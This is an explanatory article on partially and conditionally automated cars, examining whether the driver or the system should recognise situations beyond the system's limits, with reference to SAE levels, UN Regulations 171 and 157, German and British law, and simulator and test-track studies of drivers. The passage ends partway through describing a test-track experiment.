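# Driver or system: who should recognise that a situation is too difficult for a partially automated car

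## What the driver and the system each do in a partially automated car

A partially automated car steers, brakes and accelerates, while a human driver watches the traffic and takes over when the system can no longer handle the situation. This works only if one of them recognises in time that the situation has become too difficult for the system. Either could do so, but the driver sees the road without seeing the calculations behind the steering, and the system has access to its own sensor readings but may interpret them wrongly. How to divide the job between them is a question of engineering, psychology and law.

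### Level 2 and Level 3

The engineering standards body SAE defines the usual terms in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). In partial automation, or Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road and the system all the time. In conditional automation, or Level 3, the system does all the driving in set conditions, and the user may look away but must take over when asked.

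| | Partial automation (Level 2) | Conditional automation (Level 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Who steers and controls speed? | The system | The system |
| Who watches the road? | The driver, all the time | The system |
| Who is meant to notice trouble? | The driver, sometimes with help from the system | The system |
| Who takes over? | The driver, with or without a warning | The user, after a warning |

The levels describe the roles the design gives the driver and the system, which may differ from what people do. A driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver, as SAE points out, "even while s/he is neglecting it". The level depends on which feature is switched on, so one car can offer Level 2 on one road and Level 3 on another. The levels don't cover automatic emergency braking because it acts only for a moment.

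Both levels need a fallback, a person or system that must drive or safely stop the car when the automated system cannot continue. At Level 2 the fallback is the driver, and at Level 3 it is still largely a human. Connected Automated Driving's online glossary entry *Dynamic driving task fallback* explains that this is because a system that can do all the driving in its set conditions may still be unable to get itself out of trouble. For example, it might be able to pull over where there is a clear hard shoulder but have no safe option where there is none. So it sends a takeover request, a signal for the user to take control immediately or within a stated time.

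The line between the two levels is less firm than the table makes it look. In *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, Carsten and Martens (2018) called it "both highly technical and highly tenuous". They asked how a person who has not been watching the road would know what action a takeover requires. They also doubted that naming the level helps a driver much, since the level leaves out what the driver wants to know, such as whether the car can change lanes or handle a roundabout.

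According to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026), BMW's Motorway Assistant, a Level 2 system on sale in 2026, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h. They must stay attentive, and they can confirm a lane change with a glance. Other Level 2 systems now work in cities. In *I Tried Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro*, Hogan describes a 25-minute ride through downtown San Francisco with a system that handles traffic lights, pedestrians and construction zones, though the person at the wheel was still legally driving. The American name of Tesla's rival product includes the word "Supervised".

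A current Level 3 product is harder to find. BMW introduced one, Personal Pilot L3, in 2024. It let the driver read emails while the car drove itself on motorways at up to 60 km/h, which in practice meant in traffic jams. It cost €6,000 and needed expensive laser sensors. The package containing the newer Level 2 assistant costs €1,450 in the iX3, according to electrive. Padeanu (2026) reported in November, in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, that BMW had left the Level 3 option out of the facelifted 7 Series, citing weak demand. Mercedes has dropped its Drive Pilot system from the new S-Class and the revised EQS. Mercedes's technology chief conceded that the system had been of limited practical use, according to a Chinese news report by 凤凰网, *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026).

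The clearest working examples of Level 3 in late 2026 are therefore two Chinese cars that private buyers cannot buy. The Deepal SL03 drives itself at up to 50 km/h on congested expressways in Chongqing, and the Arcfox Alpha S6 at up to 80 km/h on set roads in Beijing. Designated companies run both, and members of the public can hail a ride, according to 新浪汽车's *工信部公布首批L3级自动驾驶车型准入许可，两款车暂不面向个人销售* (2026). Volkswagen is testing Level 3 in China and aims to deliver cars in 2027, according to Lambert's *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (2026). General Motors plans an "eyes-off" system for a 2028 Cadillac. For now, though, S&P Global Mobility (2026) says the industry is putting its effort into hands-free Level 2. Almost everyone who buys an automated car in the next year or two will buy one that relies on the driver to notice trouble.

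### One takeover from start to finish

Suppose a Level 2 car is travelling along a motorway with the driver's hands off the wheel. Ahead, a road crew has shifted the lanes to the left with temporary yellow lines and a row of cones, but has left the old white lines in place. A takeover then runs through seven links:

1. The limit arises. The car's camera picks up both sets of lines, and the software follows the white ones, which lead into the cones.
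2. Someone notices. The driver may see that the car is not moving left with the traffic, or the system may register that its chosen lane has an obstacle in it.
3. The driver gets an alert, such as a chime or a vibrating seat.
4. The driver looks at the road.
5. The driver understands what is wrong, in this case that the car is following the wrong lines.
6. The driver decides what to do: steer left, brake, or both.
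7. The driver acts.

Who should judge whether a situation is too difficult is a question about the second link, and the answer affects the links after it. A driver who notices the problem unaided needs no alert, is already looking at the road and probably understands much of what is happening. If the system detects the problem instead, the driver may know nothing about it, particularly at Level 3, where the user could be writing an email. If neither detects it, the remaining links never happen, or happen only after the car has hit something.

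The longer a driver takes to notice a problem, the less time is left to respond. At 130 km/h a car covers about 36 metres every second. If the confusing lines become visible 200 metres before the cones, the driver has about five and a half seconds to notice the problem, decide what to do and steer. A driver who spends three of those seconds working out that the car will not move over has two and a half left for the rest.

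### Three kinds of system limit

A system limit is any condition in which the driver can no longer safely rely on the system to drive, whether or not the system detects it. The roadworks are one example. Limits arise in quite different ways, which affects whether the driver or the system can notice them first.

Some difficult situations arise because the car leaves its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the maker designed the system. For example, a motorway may become an ordinary road with junctions and cyclists. The system should usually recognise this first, because a stored map and a satellite position can show the end of the motorway several kilometres ahead, long before the driver sees a sign. It is also hard for the driver to keep track of the domain, which can be narrow and rather arbitrary. According to 凤凰网, Drive Pilot worked only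 on congested motorways, in daylight and fine weather, and within areas that Mercedes had mapped in detail. But maps don't show every boundary, and a driver can see heavy rain ahead before it reaches the car's sensors.

In other cases the car stays within its domain but its sensors work less well, as when low sun blinds a camera or fog cuts its range. Either the driver or the system might notice first. The driver can see fog and may well think of slowing down, but cannot see the camera's picture, which glare might wash out even while the driver, behind a sun visor, has a good view. Mud or packed snow over a radar is also invisible from inside the car. The system can detect such problems directly if its engineers built in a check on the quality of its sensor data, and it then has an advantage over the driver.

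The hardest limits are those where the sensors work but the system misreads the scene. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) describes a possible case from August 2026, in which a driver reported that a Tesla failed to stop at an active railway crossing and nearly drove into a train. This is one driver's account, and it does not establish the cause. But if the cameras had a clear view of the crossing, the fault lay in how the software interpreted it.

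When the system misreads a scene, usually only the driver can notice early. The system would check itself against the same faulty interpretation, so software that has failed to recognise a crossing has no basis for warning about it. A second source of information can help, such as a map that marks the crossing or a radar echo from an object the camera software has missed. Without one, the problem goes unnoticed unless a human is watching. Relying on the driver is tolerable at Level 2, if the driver really does watch. At Level 3 the user is allowed not to watch, so the maker has to make such misreadings very rare or build in an independent way of catching them.

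### Internal confidence and silent failure

Software that recognises objects commonly attaches a score to each result. It might give 0.97 to identifying the shape ahead as a lorry, and 0.55 to identifying a faint line as the edge of the lane. These scores are a simple form of internal confidence, which is the system's own estimate, if it computes one, of how likely its perception or plan is to be right. Ideally, about 97 in a hundred results that score 0.97 would be correct. How accurate the scores are depends on how engineers compute and test them, and a system can give a high score to a wrong result.

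Cars on sale generally do not show the driver this estimate as a number. When Carsten and Martens reviewed the displays of several Level 2 cars in 2018, they found symbols and pictures. In a Volvo S90 and a Mercedes E-Class, a steering-wheel symbol turned from green to grey when the steering function was on but not working properly. Tesla and BMW coloured the lane lines when the system had detected them, and Tesla also drew the surrounding vehicles. Makers have redesigned their screens since then, and there may be exceptions, but a symbol that is either green or grey cannot show that the system is 55 per cent sure of the lane. A drawing of everything the car has detected does not make it easy to work out what it has missed, because the driver would have to keep looking away from the road to compare it with the picture, object by object.

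The system could at least warn the driver when its internal confidence is low. In a silent failure, however, it keeps driving wrongly without a warning, so the driver has no sign of the problem. In the roadworks example, the car follows the old white lines towards the cones while the steering symbol stays green and no chime sounds. Up to the moment when the car should move left, the drive feels the same as it did for the previous ten minutes.

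Carsten and Martens described a design weakness in the Level 2 systems of the time. Most would not switch on unless they could detect lane markings, but a system that lost the markings later might not give a noticeable warning. Some cars sounded an alarm only if the driver was not holding the wheel. A driver who was watching the road would notice the small change from green to grey on the display only by chance, and might discover the problem when the car began to drift. For the driver, a system that has stopped steering differs little from one that steers wrongly. Carsten and Martens wrote that people tend to assume that a system which is on is working, and that it will warn them when it is not.

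### Bainbridge's irony

People had difficulty monitoring machines that rarely fail before there were automated cars. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) dealt mainly with chemical plants and other industrial processes, with some examples from aircraft. It argues that designers automate a job because they regard the human operator as unreliable, but leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate, including watching for rare failures and handling them. Automating the routine work also takes away the practice that would have kept the operator's skills up.

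Bainbridge argued that manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may take over as a beginner, when something is already wrong and the task needs more skill than usual. Operators also keep a running mental picture of what the process is doing, which takes time to build. Some came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to acquire it, but someone who has to step in suddenly must act without it. She also cited laboratory studies of vigilance, going back to 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

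She also saw that automation can hide a growing fault. A controller that keeps correcting for the fault holds everything steady, so the operator sees no trend until the fault is beyond control. Similarly, a car that makes ever larger steering corrections in a strengthening crosswind would hide the growing difficulty from its driver. She advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

This applies only partly to driving. A motorway offers more to look at than a panel of steady dials, and most owners of Level 2 cars still drive by hand some of the time, so their skills should fade less than a plant operator's. Bainbridge thought it impossible for an operator to check a fast computer step by step, but a driver can judge the results of the computer's decisions by looking through the windscreen. However, some of her operators had minutes to work out what was happening, while a driver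 in the middle lane at 130 km/h has a few seconds. She also recommended stopping a process automatically where that was cheap and simple, but stopping a car in the middle lane of a motorway is itself dangerous.

Since people cannot watch reliably for rare events, Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do it. She then asked who would notice when the alarm was not working properly. An operator will not keep checking equipment that has behaved well for a long time. The designer of a car that warns its driver of trouble faces the same problem, because the more dependable the warnings have been, the less reason the driver has to look up without one.

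## What standards and laws say about who must notice a system limit

Standards and laws can give the job of noticing a system limit to the driver, to the system, or to both. This affects who is at fault when a warning never comes. There are four main arrangements:

- Driver alone. The driver watches the road and decides when to take over. The system may give warnings, but the driver cannot count on them.
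- System alone. The system has to detect every limit and send a takeover request, and the user need not act until it does.
- Either one. The system has to send a request when it detects a limit, but the user must also take over without a request if the need is plain.
- Driver decides on request. The system detects a possible limit and asks for a takeover, which the driver may accept or refuse.

The person at the wheel can normally take over at any moment under all four arrangements, which differ in when that person must do so.

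A carmaker has to satisfy approval rules before selling a car, while the person at the wheel has to obey traffic law. Different bodies write these rules, so if the system misses a limit it should detect, there may be no rule requiring anyone else to notice it.

### Level 2 and Level 3 in the SAE standard

SAE's taxonomy is not a law, but regulators borrow from it. Its Level 2 follows the driver-alone arrangement.

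At Level 3, the system has to send a timely takeover request when it is about to leave its operational design domain or when a fault affects its driving. SAE calls the person who must respond the fallback-ready user. CCAM Taxonomy's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), a European glossary entry, reproduces the definition (DDT is the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of driving). The user must be receptive to requests and to "evident" vehicle failures that affect driving. SAE's example is a broken tie rod, one of the parts that turn the front wheels. The user feels the car pull to one side and takes over without a request. SAE distinguishes being receptive from monitoring, since someone can hear a fire alarm without having watched it.

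Level 3 therefore relies on the system alone to notice its limits, with a narrow exception for evident vehicle failures. In the roadworks example, nothing in the vehicle has broken, so the user has no evident failure to respond to. Fog is easier to notice, but it isn't a vehicle failure either. The system should detect both, and if it doesn't, SAE makes no one else responsible for doing so. SAE also doesn't set a test for whether a failure is evident to someone busy with an email.

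### Inagaki and Sheridan's criticism of Level 3

Another gap opens after the system has sent its request. Under the 2016 edition of the SAE standard, a Level 3 system switches itself off some time later, even if the user has not taken over. Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan, who study how people and machines share control, objected in 2019 that this can leave a moving car with nobody in control. The user may miss the request, misunderstand the situation or not know what to do. They compared SAE's design with three others:

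| Design of the request | What happens if the user does not take over |
|---|---|
| SAE's design: "take over within a set time" | The system switches off when the time is up |
| Keep driving: the same message | The system goes on driving as well as it can and tries to reach a safe state, such as a stop on the hard shoulder |
| Veto: "take over, or refuse" | If the user refuses, the system tries to reach a safe state; if the user does nothing, it switches off when the time is up |
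| Immediate: "take over now" | The system switches off almost at once |

Let *p* be the probability that the user takes over in time. A successful takeover has benefit *a*, a fallback by the system has benefit *b*, and a car with nobody in control does harm *c*. The expected value of SAE's design is *ap − c(1 − p)*. If the system keeps driving, the value is *ap + b(1 − p)*, which is higher by *(b + c)(1 − p)*. If one user in ten failed to respond, the gain would be a tenth of *b + c*. In the veto design, if the user refuses with probability *v*, the value is *(b + c)v* higher than in SAE's design. The immediate design does worst because it leaves the user so little time, which makes a takeover less likely and lowers its quality.

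The result follows almost directly from the assumption that a car under some control is better than a car under none, which is hard to dispute. Inagaki and Sheridan's assumption that *p* is the same whether or not the system keeps driving is more questionable, because users who know that the system will keep driving might respond less often. Some of the gain would then disappear. The loss would be larger the worse a fallback by the system is compared with a takeover by the driver.

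They proposed two ways to fix the definition. SAE could restore a level from its 2014 edition, in which the system asks the driver to take over but can reach a safe state on its own, and place it between Levels 3 and 4. Or it could add that ability to Level 3. They also suggested letting the driver and the system share the steering during the handover.

One objection is that a car that can always bring itself to a safe stop is already at Level 4. The reply was that a Level 4 system does not rely on anyone responding, while the proposed system requests a response and does what it can if none comes. SAE's 2021 edition allows a Level 3 system to stop the car by itself but does not require it. Neither measure helps when the system never sends a request, because both depend on the system detecting its limit.

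### UN Regulation 171 for Level 2 cars

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, an authority must approve a type of car before the maker can sell it. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the requirements for Level 2 systems. Some countries outside Europe also apply UNECE's vehicle rules. The United States does not use this approval system, and its regulator relies heavily on investigating defects after cars go on sale.

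In the regulation's introduction, UNECE says that "the system may not be capable of recognizing certain environmental conditions". It expects the driver to be in control at all times, and responsibility never passes to the system. The maker must still build a system that helps the driver notice limits, but how strict this obligation is depends on the wording. If UNECE writes that the system "shall" do something, the system must always do it, whereas with "shall aim to" UNECE accepts that the system may not always succeed.

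The regulation's term for the limits and conditions that a maker sets for its system is "system boundaries". The main paragraphs on them work as follows:

1. The system "shall aim to" detect its boundaries while it is on.
2. If it identifies that it has crossed one, it must notify the driver immediately, go into stand-by and end its assistance in a way that the driver can control.
3. If it identifies that it is approaching one, it must inform the driver "with appropriate lead time". UNECE gives no number of seconds.
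4. The maker must describe the boundaries, identify those the system can detect, and explain how it detects them.
5. If the system cannot detect a declared boundary, the maker must document this and satisfy the approval authority that it does not affect safe operation.

Suppose a Level 2 car cannot detect when fog has become too thick for its cameras. UNECE's list of conditions for makers to consider includes fog and mist. The maker could still get approval by declaring the problem and persuading the authority that the car remains safe, perhaps because an attentive driver would see the fog. The maker would then have followed the rules even though the car gives no fog warning.

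The maker also fills in a form covering motorway roadworks, railway crossings, toll stations and several other road events, stating for each whether the system will be unable to respond, will respond on detection or will give an early warning. An approval file may therefore record that a system does not respond to railway crossings, which the driver needs to know. The maker must explain the system's boundaries to drivers in plain language and free of charge, but UNECE acknowledges that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand the explanation.

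UNECE is stricter about equipment faults, such as mud on a radar, than about conditions such as fog in front of a camera. The system must be able to detect failures such as a blocked or misaligned sensor. The driver has less protection when nothing is faulty but the system misreads the scene. The manufacturer's safety analysis must cover this risk, but on the road the system has to tell the driver only about boundaries and failures it has detected.

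The regulation partly corrects a weakness that Carsten and Martens described in 2018, when a system that lost the lane markings might only turn a symbol grey. If the steering reaches its limit and the car starts to drift over a lane line, the system must now keep helping as far as it can and give a visual warning together with a sound or a vibration. For other boundaries, UNECE lets the maker choose visual, audible or tactile signals, or a mixture, to suit the circumstances, so a silent symbol might still be enough for approval in some cases.

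Regulation 171 thus leaves the driver alone responsible for noticing a system limit, although the system must help where it can and warn a driver who stops paying attention. The regulation also lets the driver decide on some manoeuvres: the system may propose one, such as a lane change, and carry it out only if the driver confirms. The driver must still notice without any prompting that the system cannot cope.

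### The 2026 amendments and Tesla's application

In January 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed further draft amendments to Regulation 171 and sent them for a vote in June. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), a record of the negotiations, the draft covers manoeuvres that the system starts by itself, both away from motorways and while the driver's hands are off the wheel, and strengthens driver monitoring.

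Norway's representative welcomed the stronger monitoring but thought that more hands-off driving and more system-initiated manoeuvres might bring these systems too close to automated driving. At the same session he welcomed the new rules for automated driving systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), so his concern was with cars that do nearly all the driving but leave the driver to notice when the car cannot handle a situation.

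China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions of the regulation were safe enough, and Norway raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each set of amendments added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies, which did not answer the question. The chair of the working party said that it would welcome safety data from all delegations.

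Norway's argument is good because the amendments leave the driver solely responsible for noticing limits while taking away two things that keep a driver involved: holding the wheel and starting each manoeuvre. UNECE wrote in the original regulation that drivers will tend to trust a better system more and supervise it less closely. Better monitoring may make up for this, but showing that it does would require the kind of evidence China asked for.

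Smaller drafts from spring 2026 deal with the older versions of the regulation. One revises the paragraph on detecting boundaries and adds an introductory paragraph on using data to review the regulation continuously (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Another draft, from March, concerns hands-off driving on "highway-like" roads (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) raises the same issue in the European Union. Some of its functions went beyond Regulation 171, so Tesla sought an exemption for new technology through the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW. In November 2025 RDW said that Tesla was due to show in February 2026 that the system met the requirements. Under EU law, a national authority can grant provisional approval for its own territory, which other member states may accept. Approval for the whole EU needs a decision by the European Commission, on which member states vote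 by qualified majority (55 per cent of the states, representing 65 per cent of the population). Even with approval, the driver would still have to notice the system's limits, because it is Level 2.

### UN Regulation 157 and the global rules of 2026

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways at up to 130 km/h. Its central requirement is that the system "shall recognise all situations" that call for a handover to the driver, without the qualifier "aim to". This is much stronger than anything in Regulation 171 and makes the system alone responsible for recognising these situations.

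UNECE distinguishes between planned events, which the system knows about in advance, and unplanned ones. For a planned event, such as the motorway exit, the system must request a takeover early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver does not respond. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry, the system must send the request as soon as it detects the event. If the driver has not responded after a set time, the car carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre. In effect, this makes the ability that Inagaki and Sheridan wanted in Level 3 a legal requirement.

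The system must also continuously check for faults and monitor how far its sensors can detect. It must adapt its speed to the weather and always be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle in its lane. It should therefore slow down in fog as its sensor range shrinks.

Requiring a system to recognise all such situations does not make this technically possible. If a system misreads the lines at the roadworks, its maker may have broken the rule, but that does not protect a user who is looking at a screen as the car approaches the cones.

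The UNECE regulation requires the system to check that the user is in the seat, belted and available to take over. The user can also start a handover by pressing the brake or accelerator firmly enough to trigger a takeover request. But the regulation does not require the user to look out for reasons to do so, and it leaves the user's behaviour to traffic law.

The rules agreed in 2026 extend beyond motorway lane-keeping to automated driving systems in general, and they come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. On 24 June 2026, governments established a global technical regulation under a 1998 treaty that includes the United States. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists twelve votes in favour, including those of the EU, China, Japan, Britain and the United States, and three abstentions. The global regulation does not become national law automatically. According to *Proposal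 for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) by NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, each country should start work on adopting all or part of it, or explain in writing why it cannot.

The other version, draft UN Regulation 185, falls under the 1958 treaty on type approval and is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July 2026, which gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027.

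Under the draft global regulation, the system "shall detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task, as quoted in the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A Japanese delegate explained in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) that the drafters relied less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the maker's safety management, monitoring after sale and a "safety case". A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe. This approach suits the problem of misread scenes, which no fixed list of tests could cover, but much depends on how hard the authorities question the maker's argument.

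Both versions allow for systems with a fallback user and systems without one. In April 2026 SAE proposed wording for the official guidance that would stop makers from treating the two differently at the edge of the design domain. Both kinds would have to aim to stop in a safe place after leaving the domain (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). Under another draft, a system would need a way to detect instructions from road-safety agents, such as a police officer directing traffic, but could then hand over to the fallback user if it cannot follow them itself (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

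China published its own mandatory standard on 30 July 2026, and it applies to new types of car from July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that the standard requires a Level 3 system to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre if the fallback user fails to take over.

### Germany and Britain: thick fog and no request

Whether a user must ever act without a request depends on national law, and Germany and Britain differ. Under section 1b of the German Road Traffic Act, in force since 2017, the user of a Level 3 system may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over. The user must take over without delay when the system asks, or when the user recognises, or must recognise because of "obvious circumstances", that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer exist. This either-one arrangement is wider than SAE's exception for evident failures because it also covers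 what is happening outside the car.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the system alone is responsible for noticing its limits. The Act calls the person at the wheel the "user-in-charge". According to BSI's *Fallback user* (2023), a fallback user on British roads will have this role. To qualify as self-driving, a car must be able to drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings in order to step in. If the user needs to take over, the system issues a takeover request, which the Act calls a "transition demand", and allows time to respond. Until that time runs out, the user is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. In 2025 the government planned to bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

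Suppose that a car enters thick fog on a motorway. Its manual limits the system to clear weather, but the system neither slows down nor sends a request, and the car runs into a stationary lorry. The rules give different answers about who should have noticed:

| Rule | Arrangement | Who should have acted on the fog? |
|---|---|---|
| SAE Level 2 | Driver alone | The driver |
| UN Regulation 171 | Driver alone, with help from the system | The driver, even if the maker had declared that the system could not detect fog |
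| SAE Level 3 | System alone, except for evident vehicle failures | The system |
| UN Regulation 157 | System alone | The system, by slowing down and sending a request |
| German section 1b | Either one | The system, and also the user if the fog was obvious |
| British Act | System alone | The system |

In Germany, a user who looked up, saw the fog, knew from the manual that the system was not intended for it and went back to an email has clearly broken the duty. The case is harder if the user never looked up, because a court would have to decide whether the fog was obvious to someone who was allowed to look away. Fog that suddenly turns the windscreen white is hard to miss, even from the corner of an eye, but fog that thickens over ten minutes can go unnoticed. The user would also have to realise that fog took the car outside its intended use. The car's speed might help to settle the matter,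 because German drivers may not exceed 50 km/h when fog cuts visibility below 50 metres, and a car doing 100 km/h in such fog is plainly not handling the conditions properly.

In Britain the user has committed no driving offence, whether or not they saw the fog. The regulator would turn to the company responsible for the system. Insurance should compensate the victims in either country, so the two laws differ mainly over blame and punishment.

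The best argument for the German rule is that it covers failures the system gives no warning of. If the system fails to detect fog, only the user can notice it, and it seems odd to excuse someone who sees the danger and does nothing. But circumstances look more obvious after a crash than before it. A careful user would have to keep looking up to check for obvious problems, which undermines much of the permission to look away. The rule also lets a manufacturer shift some of the blame to a user who was far less able to prevent the failure.

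The British rule is clearer, and it puts pressure on the company that can improve the system. It also fits Bainbridge's point that people are bad at watching for rare events. However, it depends entirely on the system detecting its own limits. It may also discourage a user who sees the danger from taking over, since anyone who does so becomes the driver again and is legally responsible for what happens next.

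A compromise would keep only the half of the German duty that requires users to act on a danger they have actually recognised. Users would then not have to keep watch, but it would be difficult to prove what a user had recognised. A cabin camera might show that someone looked up for two seconds before the crash, but not whether they understood that the fog was too thick for the car.

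## How a driver can judge the system without seeing its confidence

The driver of a Level 2 car has to notice the system's limits but generally cannot see its internal confidence. In September 2024 HF-IRADS, an organisation concerned with human factors in vehicle regulation, raised this problem with the UN's drafters in a paper titled "DCAS: how does the driver know what the system can do?" DCAS (driver control assistance systems) is the UN's name for the Level 2 systems that Regulation 171 covers. GlobalAutoRegs' *Human Factors in International Regulations for Automated Driving Systems* lists the paper among those for a workshop on letting such systems do more of the driving. Mütze argued at the time, in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, that regulators should prohibit both at Level 2 until scientists agree they are safe.

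### Five cues and what they reveal

A driver can judge the system from five things: limits remembered from the manual, road and weather conditions, odd behaviour by the car, objects missing from its display, and past experience. None of them measures the system's confidence, and each works better for some kinds of system limit than for others.

| Cue | Leaving the operational design domain | Sensors working less well | Misreading the scene |
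|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered limits | Good, if the driver recalls them in time | Good for fog or low sun | Only for scenes the maker has listed, such as roadworks |
| Road and weather | Good for junctions, cyclists or heavy rain | Good for weather, useless for mud on a radar | A hint at best, such as two sets of lane lines |
| Odd behaviour | Weak, since the car may drive normally at first | Fair, if the car starts to weave | Good, but late |
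| Missing objects | Weak | Fair | Good if the car has missed an object, useless if it has seen everything and planned badly |
| Past experience | Good on familiar roads | Fair for common conditions | Poor for rare errors |

Some cues also come earlier than others. At the roadworks, a driver who remembers that the system cannot follow temporary lines can take over at the first warning sign, perhaps a kilometre before the cones. A driver who relies on noticing odd behaviour gets no cue until the car fails to move left, which leaves a few seconds to react.

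The display is less helpful than it seems. *Human Factors Guidelines Report 3* (Souman, van Weperen and colleagues, 2021) cites an American survey in which 82% of 51 users were confident that they knew when their car had correctly detected the lane markings. The survey did not measure whether they were right. Even a correctly detected line can be the wrong one to follow, as at the roadworks.

A driver can always use the look of the road as a cue, but it is easy to misuse because drivers naturally judge how difficult the road is for a person, not for the system. People find roadworks easy because they know that cones and yellow lines mean someone has moved the lanes. Software that lacks this knowledge, or fails to apply it, has to choose between two sets of lines. Conversely, an hour of stop-and-go traffic tires people but is about the easiest thing a machine can do on a motorway.

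The difference between a situation the system can handle and one it can't can be small. *Supporting Drivers of Partially Automated Cars through an Adaptive Digital In-Car Tutor* (Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues, 2020) describes a Level 2 system invented for a driving simulator, with plausible abilities and limits. The system could stop for a pedestrian who crossed a city street in plain view, but not for one who stepped out from behind a bus. A driver can't see through a bus either, but knows that people step out from behind buses and slows down. The system could also obey the priority signs at a junction, but could not allow for an ambulance going through a red light. To predict what the system can handle, a driver has to think about what the cameras can detect and which rules the software follows, while also watching the traffic.

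### Knowing the limits in advance

A limit described in the manual helps only if the driver has read about it, remembers it, and recognises the situation when it comes. Many drivers do not read the manual. In another American survey that Souman and colleagues cite, 48% of new car buyers had learned about adaptive cruise control (which keeps a set speed and a gap to the car in front) from the manual, 34% had learned by trial and error, and 25% had not looked for any information.

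Some owners do not even know which driver assistance features their car has. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, surveyed 1,487 American owners of recent cars that came with both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance as standard. About 17% wrongly believed that their car lacked adaptive cruise control, and 29% that it lacked lane keeping assistance. This is not dangerous in itself, because someone who has never switched a feature on is not relying on it, but owners who have not learned that a feature exists have probably not learned its limits either.

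Drivers who use these systems tend to understand broadly how they work but are less clear about their limits. Salehi et al. (2025) interviewed users of Tesla's Autopilot and found that most had a broadly correct idea of how it behaves and what it will do next, but understood its limits in city driving less well. The Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a British government review of 59 studies, found that drivers often overestimated how well Level 2 systems handle bad weather and complicated traffic. It also warned policymakers against relying too heavily on these studies when regulating newer systems that start manoeuvres by themselves.

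*Should I take over?* (Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues, 2019) tested whether telling drivers the system's limits helps them recognise when to take over. In the study, 28 people in a driving simulator watched videos of a partially automated car driving through a city. One group had received specific information about the system's capabilities and limits, and the other had received none. Participants pressed a button on the steering wheel when they felt that the car could no longer cope and they would have taken over on a real road. The researchers had already used the system description to sort the videos into those that required a takeover and those that did not.

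Overall, the information did not appear to make drivers better at deciding when to take over and when to rely on the car, even though it had in effect given them the right answers. With only 28 people in two groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, and pressing a button during a video is different from grabbing the wheel. But Boelhouwer and colleagues later reported that in their earlier simulator work, a good score on a knowledge test did not predict how well people used the automation, so drivers could apparently know a limit and still fail to apply it.

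The 2020 simulator experiment shows how often informed drivers go wrong, and where. Nineteen participants read a brochure about the invented system for ten minutes and then drove ten short scenarios, with instructions to use the automation only where it could cope. They chose wrongly in about 34% of the drives. In the five scenarios that required a takeover, the number who wrongly left the system on varied a great deal:

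| Scenario | Left the system on, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Fog on a motorway | 2 |
| Roadworks with yellow lines | 2 |
| Junction without signs, view blocked by houses | 1 |
| Bend with missing lane markings | 10 |
| Pedestrian hidden behind a bus | 12 |

Nearly everyone took over for fog, roadworks and the blind junction, where there was something obvious to see. They did badly when the problem was something they could not see, such as a missing painted line or a person behind a bus. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense, because drivers have to actively check for what is missing or hidden.

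Participants also switched the system off unnecessarily. In a second session, 20 of the 38 did so at a junction that the car could handle. Several explained that the buildings stood close to the road and might block the cameras. They had met a junction like that in the first session, so their reasoning was sensible, but it was wrong because they had no way of knowing how much the cameras could see.

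### Seeing the danger and waiting for the car

In the simulator, drivers were repeatedly told to judge the system. Without that prompt on the road, a driver may see a hazard clearly but not think of it as a problem for the car.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments on this, with 106 drivers. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) gives a more detailed analysis of two of them, with 76 drivers. Each of the 76 supervised a seemingly very reliable system for half an hour in a Volvo that followed another car at up to 70 km/h. They had first received written instructions or classroom training stressing that the system had limits, with objects in the lane as an example. Drivers who looked away too much got a reminder.

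In the test that followed, the test car passed over a crest and either a rubbish bag or an inflatable dummy car came into view in the lane, about 11 seconds ahead. The vehicle in front soon hid it again. With about 3 seconds (60 metres) to go, that vehicle pulled out of the lane and revealed the object. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

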